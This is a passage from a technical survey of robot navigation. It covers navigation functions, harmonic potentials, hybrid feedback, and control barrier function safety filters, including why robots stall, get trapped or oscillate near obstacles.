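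A star-shaped obstacle has a centre that can be joined to any other point of the obstacle by a straight line that stays inside the obstacle. The map turns the obstacle into a disc by stretching or shrinking each ray from the centre. A switching term keeps this distortion close to the obstacle, so the maps for different obstacles do not interfere. Rimon and Koditschek (1990), in *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, extended the method to trees of stars, which are obstacles made of overlapping star shapes that branch without forming a ring. Their map folds the outermost shapes into their neighbours, one layer at a time, until each tree is a single star. Three overlapping bars that form a U are a tree of stars, so the method can handle the dead end that trapped CARMEL if the designer knows its shape and position. In one simulation, Rimon and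 Koditschek built a potential for a floor plan with three branching obstacles, the deepest of which took four rounds of folding.

No smooth, invertible map can change how the free space is connected. Koditschek gives the example of a robot that has to turn to fit through narrow passages. Its configurations include an angle, which returns to its starting value after a full turn, and the resulting space cannot be deformed into a ball with smaller balls removed. Koditschek and Rimon note that Stephen Smale's results imply that smooth navigation functions exist even on spaces like this, but the existence proof does not give a formula for them.

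### Why some starts must fail

Every navigation function for a two-dimensional room with $M$ separate obstacles has at least $M$ saddle points, and exactly $M$ if it has no maxima inside the free space. We can see why by picturing $\varphi$ as a landscape in which water rises from the goal.

At first the water is a small disc around the goal, with no holes. As the level rises between equilibria, the flooded region only stretches. A new pool could appear only at another minimum, and there is none, so the water stays in one piece. At each saddle point, two arms of the water meet and enclose a new island. An island can disappear only at a maximum. Just before the level reaches 1, the water covers everything except thin rims around the obstacles and along the outer wall, so it contains $M$ islands. If there are no maxima inside the free space, there must therefore be $M$ saddle points. Each maximum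 there removes an island and so requires one extra saddle point.

(A potential with more than one minimum also needs an extra saddle point for each additional one. Foss, in *Surface selections and topological constraint evaluations for flow field analyses*, gives a general counting rule for surfaces that agrees with this. In the two-obstacle example, there are two minima and three saddle points at $k=3$, and one minimum and two saddle points at $k=4$.)

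A robot that starts exactly on a saddle point stays there, and one that starts on a curve leading into the saddle point approaches it but never gets past. So no smooth potential of this kind can bring the robot to the goal from every start. In the theorems, "almost every start" means every start except these, which lie on curves with no area, so a robot placed at random has zero probability of starting on one.

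If there is an obstacle, any continuous controller that depends only on the robot's position fails from some starts, whether or not it follows a potential. Suppose such a controller brought the robot to the goal from every start and kept robots near the goal close to it. If robots were released together from every point on a loop around an obstacle, neighbouring robots would stay neighbours, so they would still form a closed loop. That loop would still enclose the obstacle, since no robot can cross it. But eventually all the robots would be within a few centimetres of the goal, where there is no obstacle to enclose. This contradiction means that every loop around an obstacle contains at least one start from which the controller fails.

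*Stability and stabilization* illustrates the problem using the example of a dog that wants to reach a cat on the other side of an obstacle. Somewhere behind the obstacle, the dog has to change abruptly from going left to going right. Berkane and Bisoffi (2019) point out in *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* that controllers based on barrier functions have the same limit.

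### Controllers that remember a choice

The loop argument fails if the controller has memory, because two robots at almost the same place can move in different directions. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) adds this memory as a variable $m$ with three values. At $m=0$ the robot heads for the goal, and at $m=1$ or $m=-1$ it passes the obstacle on one side or the other. A robot directly behind the obstacle picks a side and keeps to it, so it also reaches the goal. CARMEL's path monitor similarly held the robot to one side of an obstacle.

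If a controller without memory switched between steering left and right at a fixed line behind the obstacle, small sensor errors could make a robot near that line switch repeatedly. Berkane and Bisoffi prevent this with hysteresis. Their controller uses different conditions for starting and stopping obstacle avoidance, so a small error cannot immediately undo a switch.

*Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) instead uses a controller that switches between whole potentials. The designer chooses several so that wherever one has an unwanted equilibrium, another is lower by at least a fixed margin. When the difference reaches that margin, the controller switches to the lower potential, so the robot keeps moving.

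These controllers reach the goal from every start, but they have limitations. The one in *Hybrid Feedback Control Design for Non-Convex Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) handles obstacles of almost any shape in the plane, even in unfamiliar surroundings. However, the commanded velocity jumps at every switch, and the path may be longer than necessary. *Hybrid Feedback Control for Global and Optimal Safe Navigation* (2024) removes both drawbacks, but only for a single spherical obstacle.

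### Harmonic potentials

Another way to exclude local minima is to choose a potential that cannot have any. A harmonic function satisfies Laplace's equation, which in the plane is

$$\frac{\partial^2\varphi}{\partial x^2}+\frac{\partial^2\varphi}{\partial y^2}=0.$$

If the function curves upward in one direction, it must curve downward in the other, which suggests why it has no minimum inside the free space. The full argument is that the value at any point is the average of the values on a small circle around it, so it cannot be lower than all of them.

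Connolly, Burns and Weiss (1990), in *Path Planning Using Laplace's Equation*, computed such potentials on a grid. Their program holds obstacle cells at 1 and the goal at 0, then repeatedly replaces every other cell's value with the average of its neighbours until nothing changes. Holding the goal at 0 makes it part of the boundary, which is essential because, as Loizou (2011) points out in *Closed Form Navigation Functions Based on Harmonic Potentials*, a function that is harmonic throughout the free space, including at the goal, and equals 1 on every edge has to be constant.

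This method can handle obstacles of any shape because the program only needs to know which cells are blocked. The program found the potential for a maze on a 55 by 44 grid in 74 seconds, and could then trace a path from any starting point in less than a second. If an obstacle or the goal moves, it has to solve the whole grid again. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of joints. Barraquand and Latombe's ten-joint arm has about $10^{20}$ configurations, far too many for this method.

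The potential can also become too flat to follow. In a long corridor with both walls held at 1, the difference between the potential and 1 shrinks by a factor of $e^\pi\approx23$ for each corridor width farther from the goal. After about twelve widths, it is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers, so the computed gradient is zero and the robot stops, even though the potential mathematically has no local minimum. Connolly and colleagues found flat areas at this precision. They switched to integers and added digits until every cell had a lower neighbour, which took up to 80 bits per cell. *Harmonic (Quantum) Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same difficulty with neural networks that represent the potential, which are hard to train for a large gradient while also satisfying Laplace's equation.

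Loizou avoids the grid by deforming each obstacle all the way to a point. In the plane, the logarithm of the distance to a point is harmonic, so the potential

$$k\ln\|x-x_{\text{goal}}\|-\sum_{i=1}^M\ln\|x-x_i\|$$

has no local minima, wherever the points are. The designer chooses $k\ge M+1$ so that the goal's pull wins at large distances. This is half of Rimon and Koditschek's $V$ with all the radii set to zero and the outer wall removed. The deformation thus does the work for which they need a large $k$. An equilibrium can still be degenerate, and Loizou's controller raises $k$ if the robot stops at one. *Correct-by-Construction Navigation Functions with Application to Sensor Based Robot Navigation* (2021) shows that this adjustment is unnecessary, because a value of $k$ computed from the number of obstacles is enough.

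### What the guarantee costs

The original theorems assume perfect information. According to the abstract of *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992), the potential encodes "complete information about the freespace and goal". If a chair moves or is missing from the map, the proof no longer applies.

The threshold for $k$ is also hard to find in advance. Rimon and Koditschek's proof bounds it by taking the worst possible value of each quantity separately. In the two-obstacle room, this gives a bound of more than 67, although $k = 4$ is enough. Nicu, Stoican and colleagues call such bounds impractical in *Safe Navigation in Cluttered Environments Via Spline-Based Harmonic Potential Fields* (2026).

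Choosing a very large $k$ to be safe also causes problems. Behind a round obstacle, the saddle point lies about $D/(2k)$ from the edge, which is only 0.02 units for $k=68$. The robot does not turn aside until it is almost touching the obstacle, and then it has to turn sharply. Rimon and Koditschek saw this in their floor plan, where the valleys that lead around obstacles lay so close to the walls that they disappeared from the plots. They concluded that the gradient changed too abruptly for practical use. Raising the parameters made the changes more abrupt, yet the theory requires high values to remove the local minima. Extra parameters moved the valleys away from the walls, but choosing them was still an open problem.

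Far from the goal, the potential can be almost flat. With $k=4$, a robot at (5, 0) in the two-obstacle room has a speed of about 0.0009, compared with a pull of 5 in the ordinary potential. With $k=10$, the speed is about $4\times10^{-12}$. Much of this slowness comes from the units, because $d^{2k}$ is enormous when $d$ is 5. If the designer measures lengths in multiples of the room's radius, the speed at $k=4$ rises to 0.16. The designer can also use only the direction of the gradient and set the speed separately, as long as the computed gradient is still distinguishable from zero.

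A robot also slows down near a saddle point. If it starts a small distance $\varepsilon$ to one side of the incoming curve, that distance grows like $\varepsilon e^{\mu t}$, where $\mu$ is the strength of the sideways curvature. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller adds $2.3/\mu$ to the time the robot takes to get away. Noise keeps this delay finite in practice, but the theorem sets no limit on it and doesn't guarantee a good path. *Optimal Navigation Functions for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2014) notes that following the gradient while ignoring the robot's dynamics will rarely minimise motor effort.

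The method is difficult to apply correctly in high dimensions. According to LaValle's *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek* (2020), this is because planners usually know the obstacles and the connections between free regions only implicitly, by testing one configuration at a time.

### Weaker assumptions

Later work has removed some of these requirements. In *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles*, Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro (2016) consider a robot that must reach the top of a wooded hill without knowing where the top is. It measures the slope under its wheels and detects trees when it gets close. In the formula, a convex function $f_0$ that the robot can measure locally replaces $d^2$, and $\beta$ includes only the trees seen so far. Each discovery changes the potential, but there are finitely many trees, so after the last discovery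 the robot follows a fixed navigation function.

The robot doesn't need a map, but it does need to know the full shape of an obstacle as soon as it detects part of it, for example by fitting an ellipse to the visible side of a trunk. There is also a condition on the shapes. For elliptical obstacles, a large enough $k$ exists if

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\cdot\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\mu_{\min}}<1+\frac{d_i}{r_i}$$

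for each obstacle. The first ratio compares the largest and smallest curvatures of $f_0$, and the second does the same for the obstacle's function $\beta_i$. The distance from the obstacle's centre to the goal is $d_i$, and $r_i$ is half the length of its longest axis. Long, flat obstacles close to the goal violate the condition, which fits the earlier result that a flat wall creates a true minimum.

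Even a round obstacle can trap the robot if the goal's potential is stretched. With $f_0=x^2+3y^2$ and a disc of radius 2 centred four units to the left of the goal, both sides of the condition equal 3, so it just fails, and Paternain and colleagues found a local minimum behind the disc. The pull toward the x-axis is three times as strong as in a round potential, enough to stop the robot from going around the disc. When they put the disc below the goal, the robot got past, although the condition still failed. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. In simulations that deliberately violated it, 99 percent of runs still reached the goal.

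They also measured how $k$ depends on clutter, in a room of radius 20 with 100 runs per setting. When the obstacles' centres were near $(\pm10,\pm10)$, $k=2$ was enough. Centres near $(\pm6,\pm6)$ required $k=7$. Those near $(\pm3,\pm3)$ required $k=15$, and with $k=10$ at least one run there ended 14 units from the goal. No run had a collision. Since the robot cannot compute the right value in advance, Paternain and colleagues start it with a low $k$. Whenever it stops short of the goal, it raises $k$ by one, moves to a random nearby point and tries again, up to a maximum. *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) later corrected the gradient field to work for all elliptical obstacles when $f_0$ is quadratic.

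Recent methods divide the problem up or learn part of it. Nicu and colleagues split a known, flat map into polygonal cells. Inside each cell, a harmonic potential drives the robot out through the chosen side. This avoids a single global $k$, but the method needs the sequence of cells as input. In *Customize Harmonic Potential Fields via Hybrid Optimization over Homotopic Paths*, Wang, Guo and Guo (2025) work with forests of overlapping star-shaped obstacles and adjust the weights of the potential so that the robot passes each obstacle on a preferred side. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots.

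*Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) learns a smooth, invertible map $g$ from the safe region to a ball. If $g$ sends the goal to the centre, $\|g(x)\|^2$ is a navigation function, but a new goal would require a new $g$. The method therefore uses separate functions for safety and convergence, both built from one map that works for every goal. Because a ball has no holes, a safe region in the plane cannot surround an obstacle, which is why the potential can avoid saddle points. For robots with inertia, the guarantee in *From Kinematic Motion Planners to Dynamic Autonomous Navigation with Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) still holds only for almost every starting state.

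### Why separately designed signals do not inherit the guarantee

In its logarithmic form, Rimon and Koditschek's potential is a weighted sum, with one term for the goal and one for each obstacle, so adding signals is not in itself a problem. The guarantee depends on choosing $k$, the weight on the goal, to suit all the obstacles together. Moving the two obstacles in the example to (2, 0.8) and (2, −0.8) leaves each one as easy to avoid as before, but $k=4$ no longer works because a local minimum appears near (2.98, 0), and $k$ has to rise to 5.

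For obstacles that are not round and separate, there may be no suitable weights. Connolly and colleagues prove this with four mazes. The mazes use two wall layouts, each with a left door and a right door, and exactly one door is open in each maze. The robot is at the same position relative to the doors in all four. In the first layout, the way out is toward the open door, while in the second, the walls force the robot to set off in the opposite direction.

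Suppose each wall and each door contributes a fixed signal and the robot follows the sum. In two layouts with different walls, opening the right door and closing the left one changes the sum by the same vector, because the walls' contributions stay the same within each layout. But the robot should switch from going left to going right in the first layout, and from going right to going left in the second. No choice of fixed signals can produce both responses, because the correct response to an open door depends on where the walls are. Connolly and colleagues add that a designer could adjust the signal strengths for each maze, but would have to solve the maze first to know how.

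## Stalling under a hard safety filter

A weighted sum lets the safety signal push the robot even when the robot is in no danger. In the earlier examples, that push closed a usable gap and shifted the resting point away from the goal. A natural remedy is to impose safety as a condition instead of adding it to the sum. The task signal then steers the robot, and a safety filter changes that signal only when following it would break the condition. This solves both problems, but the robot can still get stuck behind an obstacle, and making the filter more or less cautious does not free it.

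### The nearest safe velocity

As before, the robot controls its velocity $u$ directly, and the filter picks the velocity closest to $g_{\text{task}}$ that satisfies $\nabla h\cdot u\ge-\alpha h$, where $h$ is the barrier function. Since $h$ changes at the rate $\nabla h\cdot u$, the condition implies $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a robot that starts safe stays safe.

In the plane, the allowed velocities form a half-plane. If $g_{\text{task}}$ lies inside it, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, the filter replaces $g_{\text{task}}$ with the closest allowed velocity, which is its perpendicular projection onto the edge of the half-plane. In both cases, the filtered velocity is $u=g_{\text{task}}+\lambda\nabla h$, where $\lambda\ge0$ is the smallest value that meets the safety condition.

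At the goal, the task signal is zero and $h$ is positive, so the filter does nothing and the robot stays there. The robot can also still pass through gaps. In the earlier example with obstacles at (2, 1) and (2, −1), suppose each obstacle has a radius of 0.5 and its own condition. With $\alpha=1$, a robot on the x-axis slows down in front of the gap, but its speed never falls below 0.87 before it is through. With the weighted sum, the robot stopped in front of the gap once the safety weight exceeded 3.44.

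This advantage depends on an accurate barrier function. *FORMULA* (2026), which steers teams of robots in formation with learned barrier functions, reports that overly cautious barriers can stop the team in a narrow passage it could physically cross.

### Where the filter stops the robot

Suppose the filtered robot stops somewhere other than the goal. Its velocity is zero although $g_{\text{task}}$ is not, so the filter must be making a correction, and the condition holds with equality. This gives $0=-\alpha h$, so the robot is on the boundary of the safe set. It also gives

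$$g_{\text{task}}=-\lambda\nabla h\quad\text{with }\lambda>0.$$

Since $\nabla h$ points straight out of the obstacle, the task signal must point straight into it where the policy stalls. Conversely, the filter removes the inward part of the task signal on the boundary, so if the signal points straight in, the filter removes all of it and the policy stops. Such a stopping point is an undesired equilibrium.

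Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove a version of this condition for machines that cannot set their velocity freely. The condition does not contain $\alpha$, so a smaller $\alpha$ makes the robot approach more slowly but stall in the same places. The choice of barrier function $h$ does not change the number or location of these undesired equilibria either (*Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability*, 2024), because every suitable $h$ for the same obstacle has a gradient perpendicular to the same edge. Mestres and colleagues add that for a large class of barrier functions, the choice does not affect the stability of the equilibria.

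### A disc and an ellipse

Suppose the task signal is $(-x,-y)$, which sends the robot straight to a goal at the origin, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 0). On the disc's boundary, the task signal points straight into the obstacle only at (3, 0), the point farthest from the goal. The signal is also perpendicular to the boundary at (1, 0), but there it points away from the disc, so the filter does nothing.

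The single stopping point, (3, 0), is a saddle. Let $\theta$ be the robot's angle around the disc, measured from (3, 0). On the edge, the filtered robot slides at speed $2\sin\theta$, away from (3, 0) on both sides. It leaves the edge at 120 degrees, where the disc no longer blocks the straight line to the goal.

Now stretch the disc into an ellipse that is still 1 unit from centre to edge along the x-axis but 2 units along the y-axis. Its barrier function is $h=(x-2)^2+y^2/4-1$, and the stalling condition becomes

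$$x=2\lambda(x-2),\qquad y=\tfrac12\lambda y.$$

If $y=0$, the solution with a positive $\lambda$ is again (3, 0). If $y\ne0$, the second equation gives $\lambda=2$, the first then gives $x=8/3$, and the equation of the ellipse gives $y=\pm1.49$. So there are now three stopping points: (3, 0), (2.67, 1.49) and (2.67, −1.49).

The point (3, 0) has become a stable trap, and the two new points are saddles. The test for potentials still works. With distance $D$ to the goal and radius of curvature $R$ of the obstacle's edge, the sideways curvature is $1-D/R$. For the disc this is $1-3=-2$. The ellipse is flatter at (3, 0), with $R=4$, which gives $1-\tfrac34=\tfrac14$, so the robot returns to (3, 0) after a small nudge. When the ellipse's half-height passes $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, the old saddle turns into a trap and a new saddle splits off on each side.

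A short calculation shows why the robot cannot get around the ellipse. Standing still always satisfies the safety condition for a safe robot, so the zero vector is one of the allowed velocities. Since $u$ is the allowed velocity closest to $g_{\text{task}}$, and the allowed velocities form a convex set, $g_{\text{task}}\cdot u\ge\|u\|^2$. If the task signal is the downhill direction of a potential $U_{\text{task}}$, then

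$$\frac{dU_{\text{task}}}{dt}=-g_{\text{task}}\cdot u\le-\|u\|^2.$$

The task potential falls whenever the robot moves. The filtered signal is generally not a gradient, but this decrease still rules out cycles for a robot that follows a filtered gradient and controls its own velocity. It also prevents the robot in the example from ever increasing its distance from the goal. That distance is 3 at (3, 0), but along the edge of the ellipse it rises to 3.055 at the saddles before it falls, so the robot cannot take that route.

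The set of starting points that lead to the trap depends on $\alpha$, which determines how early the robot slows down and turns. If $\alpha$ is very large, the robot drives straight at the goal until it nearly touches the ellipse. It then ends up in the trap if it started behind the obstacle and within 29 degrees of the x-axis as seen from the goal, regardless of distance. If it started between 29 and 49 degrees, it also drives up to the ellipse but slides around the end. Such regions are harder to determine for other systems. Mestres and colleagues leave this problem to future work, and *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) addresses the planar linear case.

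### Counting traps, and worse behaviour

For one connected, bounded obstacle in the plane, Mestres and colleagues prove that the number of undesired equilibria is $2l-1$ for some integer $l\ge1$, provided that each is either stable or a saddle. The paths into the saddles divide the plane into $l$ regions, each with one stable point. One of these points is the goal, so $l-1$ of the undesired equilibria are stable traps and the other $l$ are saddles. The disc has $l=1$, which gives one saddle, and the ellipse has $l=2$, which gives two saddles and one trap.

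If the safe set is bounded and connected, the number of stall points is even, and half of them are traps. The number can be zero, but even a room without obstacles can have stall points. In one of their examples, the room is an empty disc of radius $\sqrt{10}$ centred at (0, 2). The robot can move in any direction, and the straight line from any point to the goal is clear. Without the wall, the nominal controller, which supplies the task signal, would bring the robot to the goal from any starting point, but along a curved route. At (3, 3) its velocity is (9, 3), straight into the wall, so the filtered robot stays there. The conflict comes from the curved route, since a controller that headed directly for the goal would never need the filter.

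A better nominal controller can often help. Mestres and colleagues show that, for a robot that can move freely in the plane and a round obstacle, the designer can always choose a linear controller that leaves only one saddle. Linear controllers are usually judged by how quickly they reach the goal without a filter, but two controllers with the same convergence rates can differ in whether they create a trap behind the obstacle. For a machine with a single motor and a U-shaped obstacle, they found a trap inside the U that stays stable under every linear controller that would reach the goal without the filter. They do not rule out that a nonlinear controller could avoid it.

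The filtered system can also keep moving forever without reaching its goal. In two dimensions, a large enough $\alpha$ excludes limit cycles, closed paths that the system repeats indefinitely. In three dimensions, Mestres and colleagues give a counterexample in which the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). Without the filter, the robot spirals in toward the x-axis while moving more slowly along it to the origin. The filter cancels the part of this motion directed into the ball but keeps the rotation, so the robot can circle forever on the far side of the ball, at $x=2.4$ and 0.92 units from the axis. No choice of $\alpha$ or barrier function removes this limit cycle.

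The circle is unstable, however, so a real robot would not stay on it for long. If the robot drifts toward the axis, it slides to a stable trap at (3, 0, 0), and if it drifts outward, it gets around the ball. The circle separates starting points that fail from those that succeed, as the two saddles do for the ellipse. The circle does not contradict the inequality above, because a spiralling signal is not the gradient of a potential.

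Some safety conditions drive a system away from its goal. Consider a cart with position $p$ and velocity $v$, whose motor sets only the acceleration, and suppose the safety rule is $v\ge p-1$. Resting at the goal, with $p=v=0$, is safe. But a cart that starts beyond $p=1$ can obey the rule only by moving farther away, and the farther it gets, the faster it has to go. Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer motors than state variables has some safe set with this defect under any controller. If the unsafe set is bounded, a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the robot within a bounded region. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear system with a flat safety boundary, like the cart's, has undesired equilibria, moves away without bound or always reaches the goal.

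### Turning the task potential

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, study a related program that has no nominal controller. Instead it contains the task as a second condition, which asks that a task potential $V$ fall at a certain rate:

$$\min_{u,w}\ \|u\|^2+p\,w^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla V\cdot u\le-\gamma(V)+w,\qquad \nabla h\cdot u\ge-\alpha(h).$$

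Here $\gamma$ sets the required rate, and $\alpha$ may be any suitable increasing function, not just multiplication by a number. The two conditions may be incompatible, so the variable $w$ relaxes the task condition, with a penalty set by $p$. The safety condition has no such variable, so the program can give up progress on the task but not safety.

Reis and colleagues show that even a disc can create a stable trap if the potential is elongated. Their disc has radius 1.5 and centre (0, 3), the goal is at the origin, and the sideways pull is six times as strong as the pull toward the obstacle. The distance to the goal from (0, 4.5), directly behind the disc, is three times the radius, so a trap forms there whenever the ratio of the two pulls exceeds three. A robot starting at (4, 4), well away from the disc, did not reach the goal. Paternain and colleagues had found the same effect in navigation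 functions.

The general test compares the curvature of $V$ and $h$. If $\nabla V=c\nabla h$ at the stopping point, Reis and colleagues prove that the point is stable when $H_V-cH_h$ is positive, where $H_V$ and $H_h$ are the matrices of second derivatives. They state the condition for all directions, but their proof needs it only for directions along the obstacle's edge. Their own example and the ellipse satisfy only this weaker condition.

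Their repair gives the controller a second thing to move. The program may rotate the task potential around the goal, which leaves the goal where it is but changes the direction of the pull everywhere else. For a robot that controls its velocity, the quantity

$$\mathcal D=\tfrac12\big(\|\nabla V\|^2\|\nabla h\|^2-(\nabla V\cdot\nabla h)^2\big)$$

is zero exactly when the two gradients line up or one of them vanishes. A third condition keeps $\mathcal D$ above a small positive number near the obstacle, so the stalling condition cannot hold there. In simulations, every robot that had got stuck before now reached the goal. The potential must not be round, because rotating a round one has no effect.

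The theorem rules out stopping points on the boundary but does not guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, point out that Reis and colleagues only assume that some velocity and rotation satisfy the added condition. Topology also limits the result. The rotation acts as a memory, but its initial value is the same wherever the robot starts. If the program always has a solution that varies continuously, neighbouring robots therefore remain neighbours, and the earlier argument about a loop of robots around an obstacle still applies. Robots from some starting positions must therefore fail to reach the goal, even if none comes to rest on the boundary.

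Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, later set a more modest target that allows saddles. They call a task potential and a set of barrier functions compatible if the program has no stable stopping point except the goal. For quadratic functions and two classes of systems, they compute a compatible potential, and the controller reshapes the original potential toward it when necessary.

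### Starting from a controller that works

Tan and Dimarogonas address a different defect of the same program, which can stop the robot away from the goal even in open space. In one example, the robot drifts away from the goal at a speed equal to its distance from it unless the controller counteracts the drift. Because the program also minimises control effort, the robot settles at a distance of $\sqrt{2/p}$ from the goal. Raising $p$ from 1 to 100 reduces this distance from 1.41 to 0.14, but no finite $p$ brings it to zero.

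Their remedy is to supply a nominal controller that is known to lower the potential, and to penalise deviations from its output instead of control effort. Under mild regularity conditions, this removes every undesired equilibrium in the interior of the safe set, as well as those on the boundary where no available action directly affects $h$. Robots that start close enough to the goal reach it, and the safety guarantee still holds. In the example, the robot reaches the goal itself for any value of $p$.

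The repair does not remove the ordinary stall behind an obstacle. With a disc of radius 2 centred at (0, 4), the point (0, 6) is an equilibrium for every $p$, before and after the repair. It is a saddle, so all but one of the simulated robots reached the goal. Tan and Dimarogonas note that no smooth controller could do better in this scene, and that in general their method does not exclude limit cycles or traps on the boundary.

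A designer can also change how the filter measures the size of a correction. Mestres and colleagues allow it to weight directions differently. In the ellipse example, suppose the filter gives squared sideways changes a quarter of the weight it gives squared forward changes. Halving all vertical distances then turns the ellipse into the disc of radius 1 and the filter into the ordinary one, so (3, 0) is again a saddle. Weakening the sideways pull also removes the trap. With the task signal $(-x,-y/2)$, the new potential falls all the way around the ellipse. Both changes suit this obstacle but may create a trap behind another one.

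*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) finds such a change by training the nominal controller together with the filter. Before training, some of the robots that started on a circle around a disc obstacle got stuck at a stable equilibrium. After training, all of them reached the goal, and their paths suggested that only one unstable equilibrium remained, which is the best possible result for a linear controller with a safety filter and a disc obstacle.

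A filter can also make training harder by giving different proposed actions the same result. At (3, 0) on the ellipse, it turns every velocity that points straight at the obstacle into zero, whether the learner proposes a speed of 1 or 10. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. If the training algorithm differentiates through the filter, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the edge vanishes. If it treats the filter as part of the environment, its value estimates have to capture the effect of aliasing indirectly. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the algorithm differentiated through the filter, but with suitable penalties this approach matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments.

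A common penalty grows with the size of the filter's correction. It discourages the policy from pushing against the obstacle, but a robot that stands still also avoids the penalty, so only the task reward encourages going around.

### Never entering and eventually arriving

Reis and Aguiar borrow a distinction from the theory of computer programs between safety, which means that a system avoids undesired situations, and liveness, which means that it eventually achieves what it is supposed to achieve. The filter can enforce safety at each instant because the safety condition involves only the current state and velocity. A robot that stands still forever meets this condition, but whether a robot eventually arrives depends on the rest of the route, which is not part of the filter's calculation.

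A stalled robot is not necessarily safe. Reis and Aguiar point out that a stable equilibrium can lie arbitrarily close to the unsafe states, which exposes the system to near-failures and forces designers to adopt wide safety margins. These margins effectively enlarge every obstacle and so narrow the gaps the robot can pass through.

On real vehicles, engineers have added a separate mechanism to get them out of stalls. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which several vehicles had to reach their goals without colliding, and deadlocks occurred with every barrier-function method tested. When two vehicles kept similar headings for too long, the controller replaced their goal-seeking commands with instructions to turn away from each other for 100 time steps. *FORMULA* similarly shifts a robot's target position in the formation when the robot is barely moving and the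 safety terms dominate.

Both methods change the nominal command and still pass the result through the filter, so the escape is as safe as the original motion. Changing the safety condition instead is riskier. Reis and Aguiar describe an earlier method that resolves deadlocks by perturbing the constraints, and warn that this could let a system already on the boundary leave the safe set.

Mestres and colleagues show that the filter adds no stopping points if the safe set consists of all states where a suitable potential for the nominal controller is below some level. The controller always lowers that potential, so the state never leaves the safe set and the filter never has to act.

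## Oscillation between signals

An oscillating system often fails to settle even though its equilibrium is in the right place, unlike a stalled robot, which has reached an equilibrium in the wrong place. Some quantity, such as a robot's distance from a wall or the number of collisions a policy causes during training, keeps overshooting its equilibrium value, first in one direction and then in the other. The swings may shrink, persist or grow. A random nudge can free a robot from a saddle point, but it doesn't help a robot that is oscillating.

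Two fixed potentials cannot cause such a cycle in continuous time, but it can arise from delays, from finite steps across an abrupt switch or a steep penalty, or from multipliers that keep changing the weights.

### Delay

Besides traps and impassable doorways, Koren and Borenstein found that their robot CARMEL oscillated near walls, and they derived a condition for when this happens. Consider a robot that drives along a wall at constant speed $V$. Its controller computes the direction $\delta$ of the combined force and commands a turning rate proportional to the difference between $\delta$ and the robot's heading $\theta$. The steering motor follows with a time constant $\tau$, the time it takes to complete about 63 percent of a change. With $k$ as the steering gain, this gives

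$$\tau\ddot\theta+\dot\theta+k\theta=k\delta.$$

If the robot drifts toward the wall, the push grows and $\delta$ turns away from the wall. Let $N$ be the angle, in radians, by which $\delta$ turns per metre of drift. For small headings, the distance to the wall changes at the rate $V\theta$, so $\delta$ changes at the rate $-NV\theta$. Differentiating the equation and substituting gives

$$\tau\dddot\theta+\ddot\theta+k\dot\theta+kNV\theta=0.$$

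The controller also recomputes the force only every $T$ seconds, so it works with an old distance. For short $T$, this replaces $\theta$ in the last term by $\theta-T\dot\theta$, which lowers the coefficient of $\dot\theta$ to $k(1-NVT)$. By the Routh criterion, a standard test for such equations, disturbances die out if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. The condition is therefore

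$$NV(\tau+T)<1.$$

The robot oscillates if a drift of $V(\tau+T)$, roughly the distance it covers before its steering responds, would turn the commanded direction by more than one radian. The gain $k$ cancels out of this condition, so gentler steering does not prevent the oscillation.

In a corridor, a drift to the left strengthens the push from the left wall and weakens the push from the right one, so $N$ is twice as large as for one wall. If the push falls with the $n$th power of distance, the condition becomes

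$$L^{n+1}>2nW^nV(T+\tau)f,$$

where $W$ is the robot's width and $f$ is the ratio of push to pull. $L$ has to be the distance from the corridor's centre line to either wall, since only then does the derivation give this formula.

Koren and Borenstein used $n=2$, a speed of 0.8 metres per second, a sampling time of 0.065 seconds, a motor time constant of 0.3 seconds and a force ratio of 0.8. CARMEL therefore travelled about 0.29 metres before its steering responded. If $W$ is the 0.8-metre diameter of its sensor ring, the right-hand side is 0.598, so $L$ must exceed 0.84 metres and the corridor has to be about 1.7 metres wide, more than twice the width of the robot. This is an estimate, because 0.8 is the average of a force ratio that fluctuated with the robot's position on the grid.

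The test runs used a map of the walls entered by hand, with the robot CARMEL's sensors switched off, so sensor noise could not affect its motion. CARMEL drove down the middle of a corridor whose left wall jutted inward after 4 metres. In a wide corridor, the robot shifted smoothly to a new path, but in a narrow one the same disturbance caused oscillations that grew until it hit a wall.

A single wall between the robot and the goal can also cause oscillation. The robot moves along the wall at the distance where the push balances the part of the pull that points into the wall. With CARMEL's values, the stability condition fails once the direction to the goal comes within about 36 degrees of the perpendicular to the wall. In the experiment, CARMEL drove fairly straight until it met a break in the wall at 20 degrees, where it began to oscillate. A stronger push would have helped by keeping the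 robot farther from the wall. In a corridor, moving away from one wall brings the robot closer to the other, so a stronger push makes oscillation more likely.

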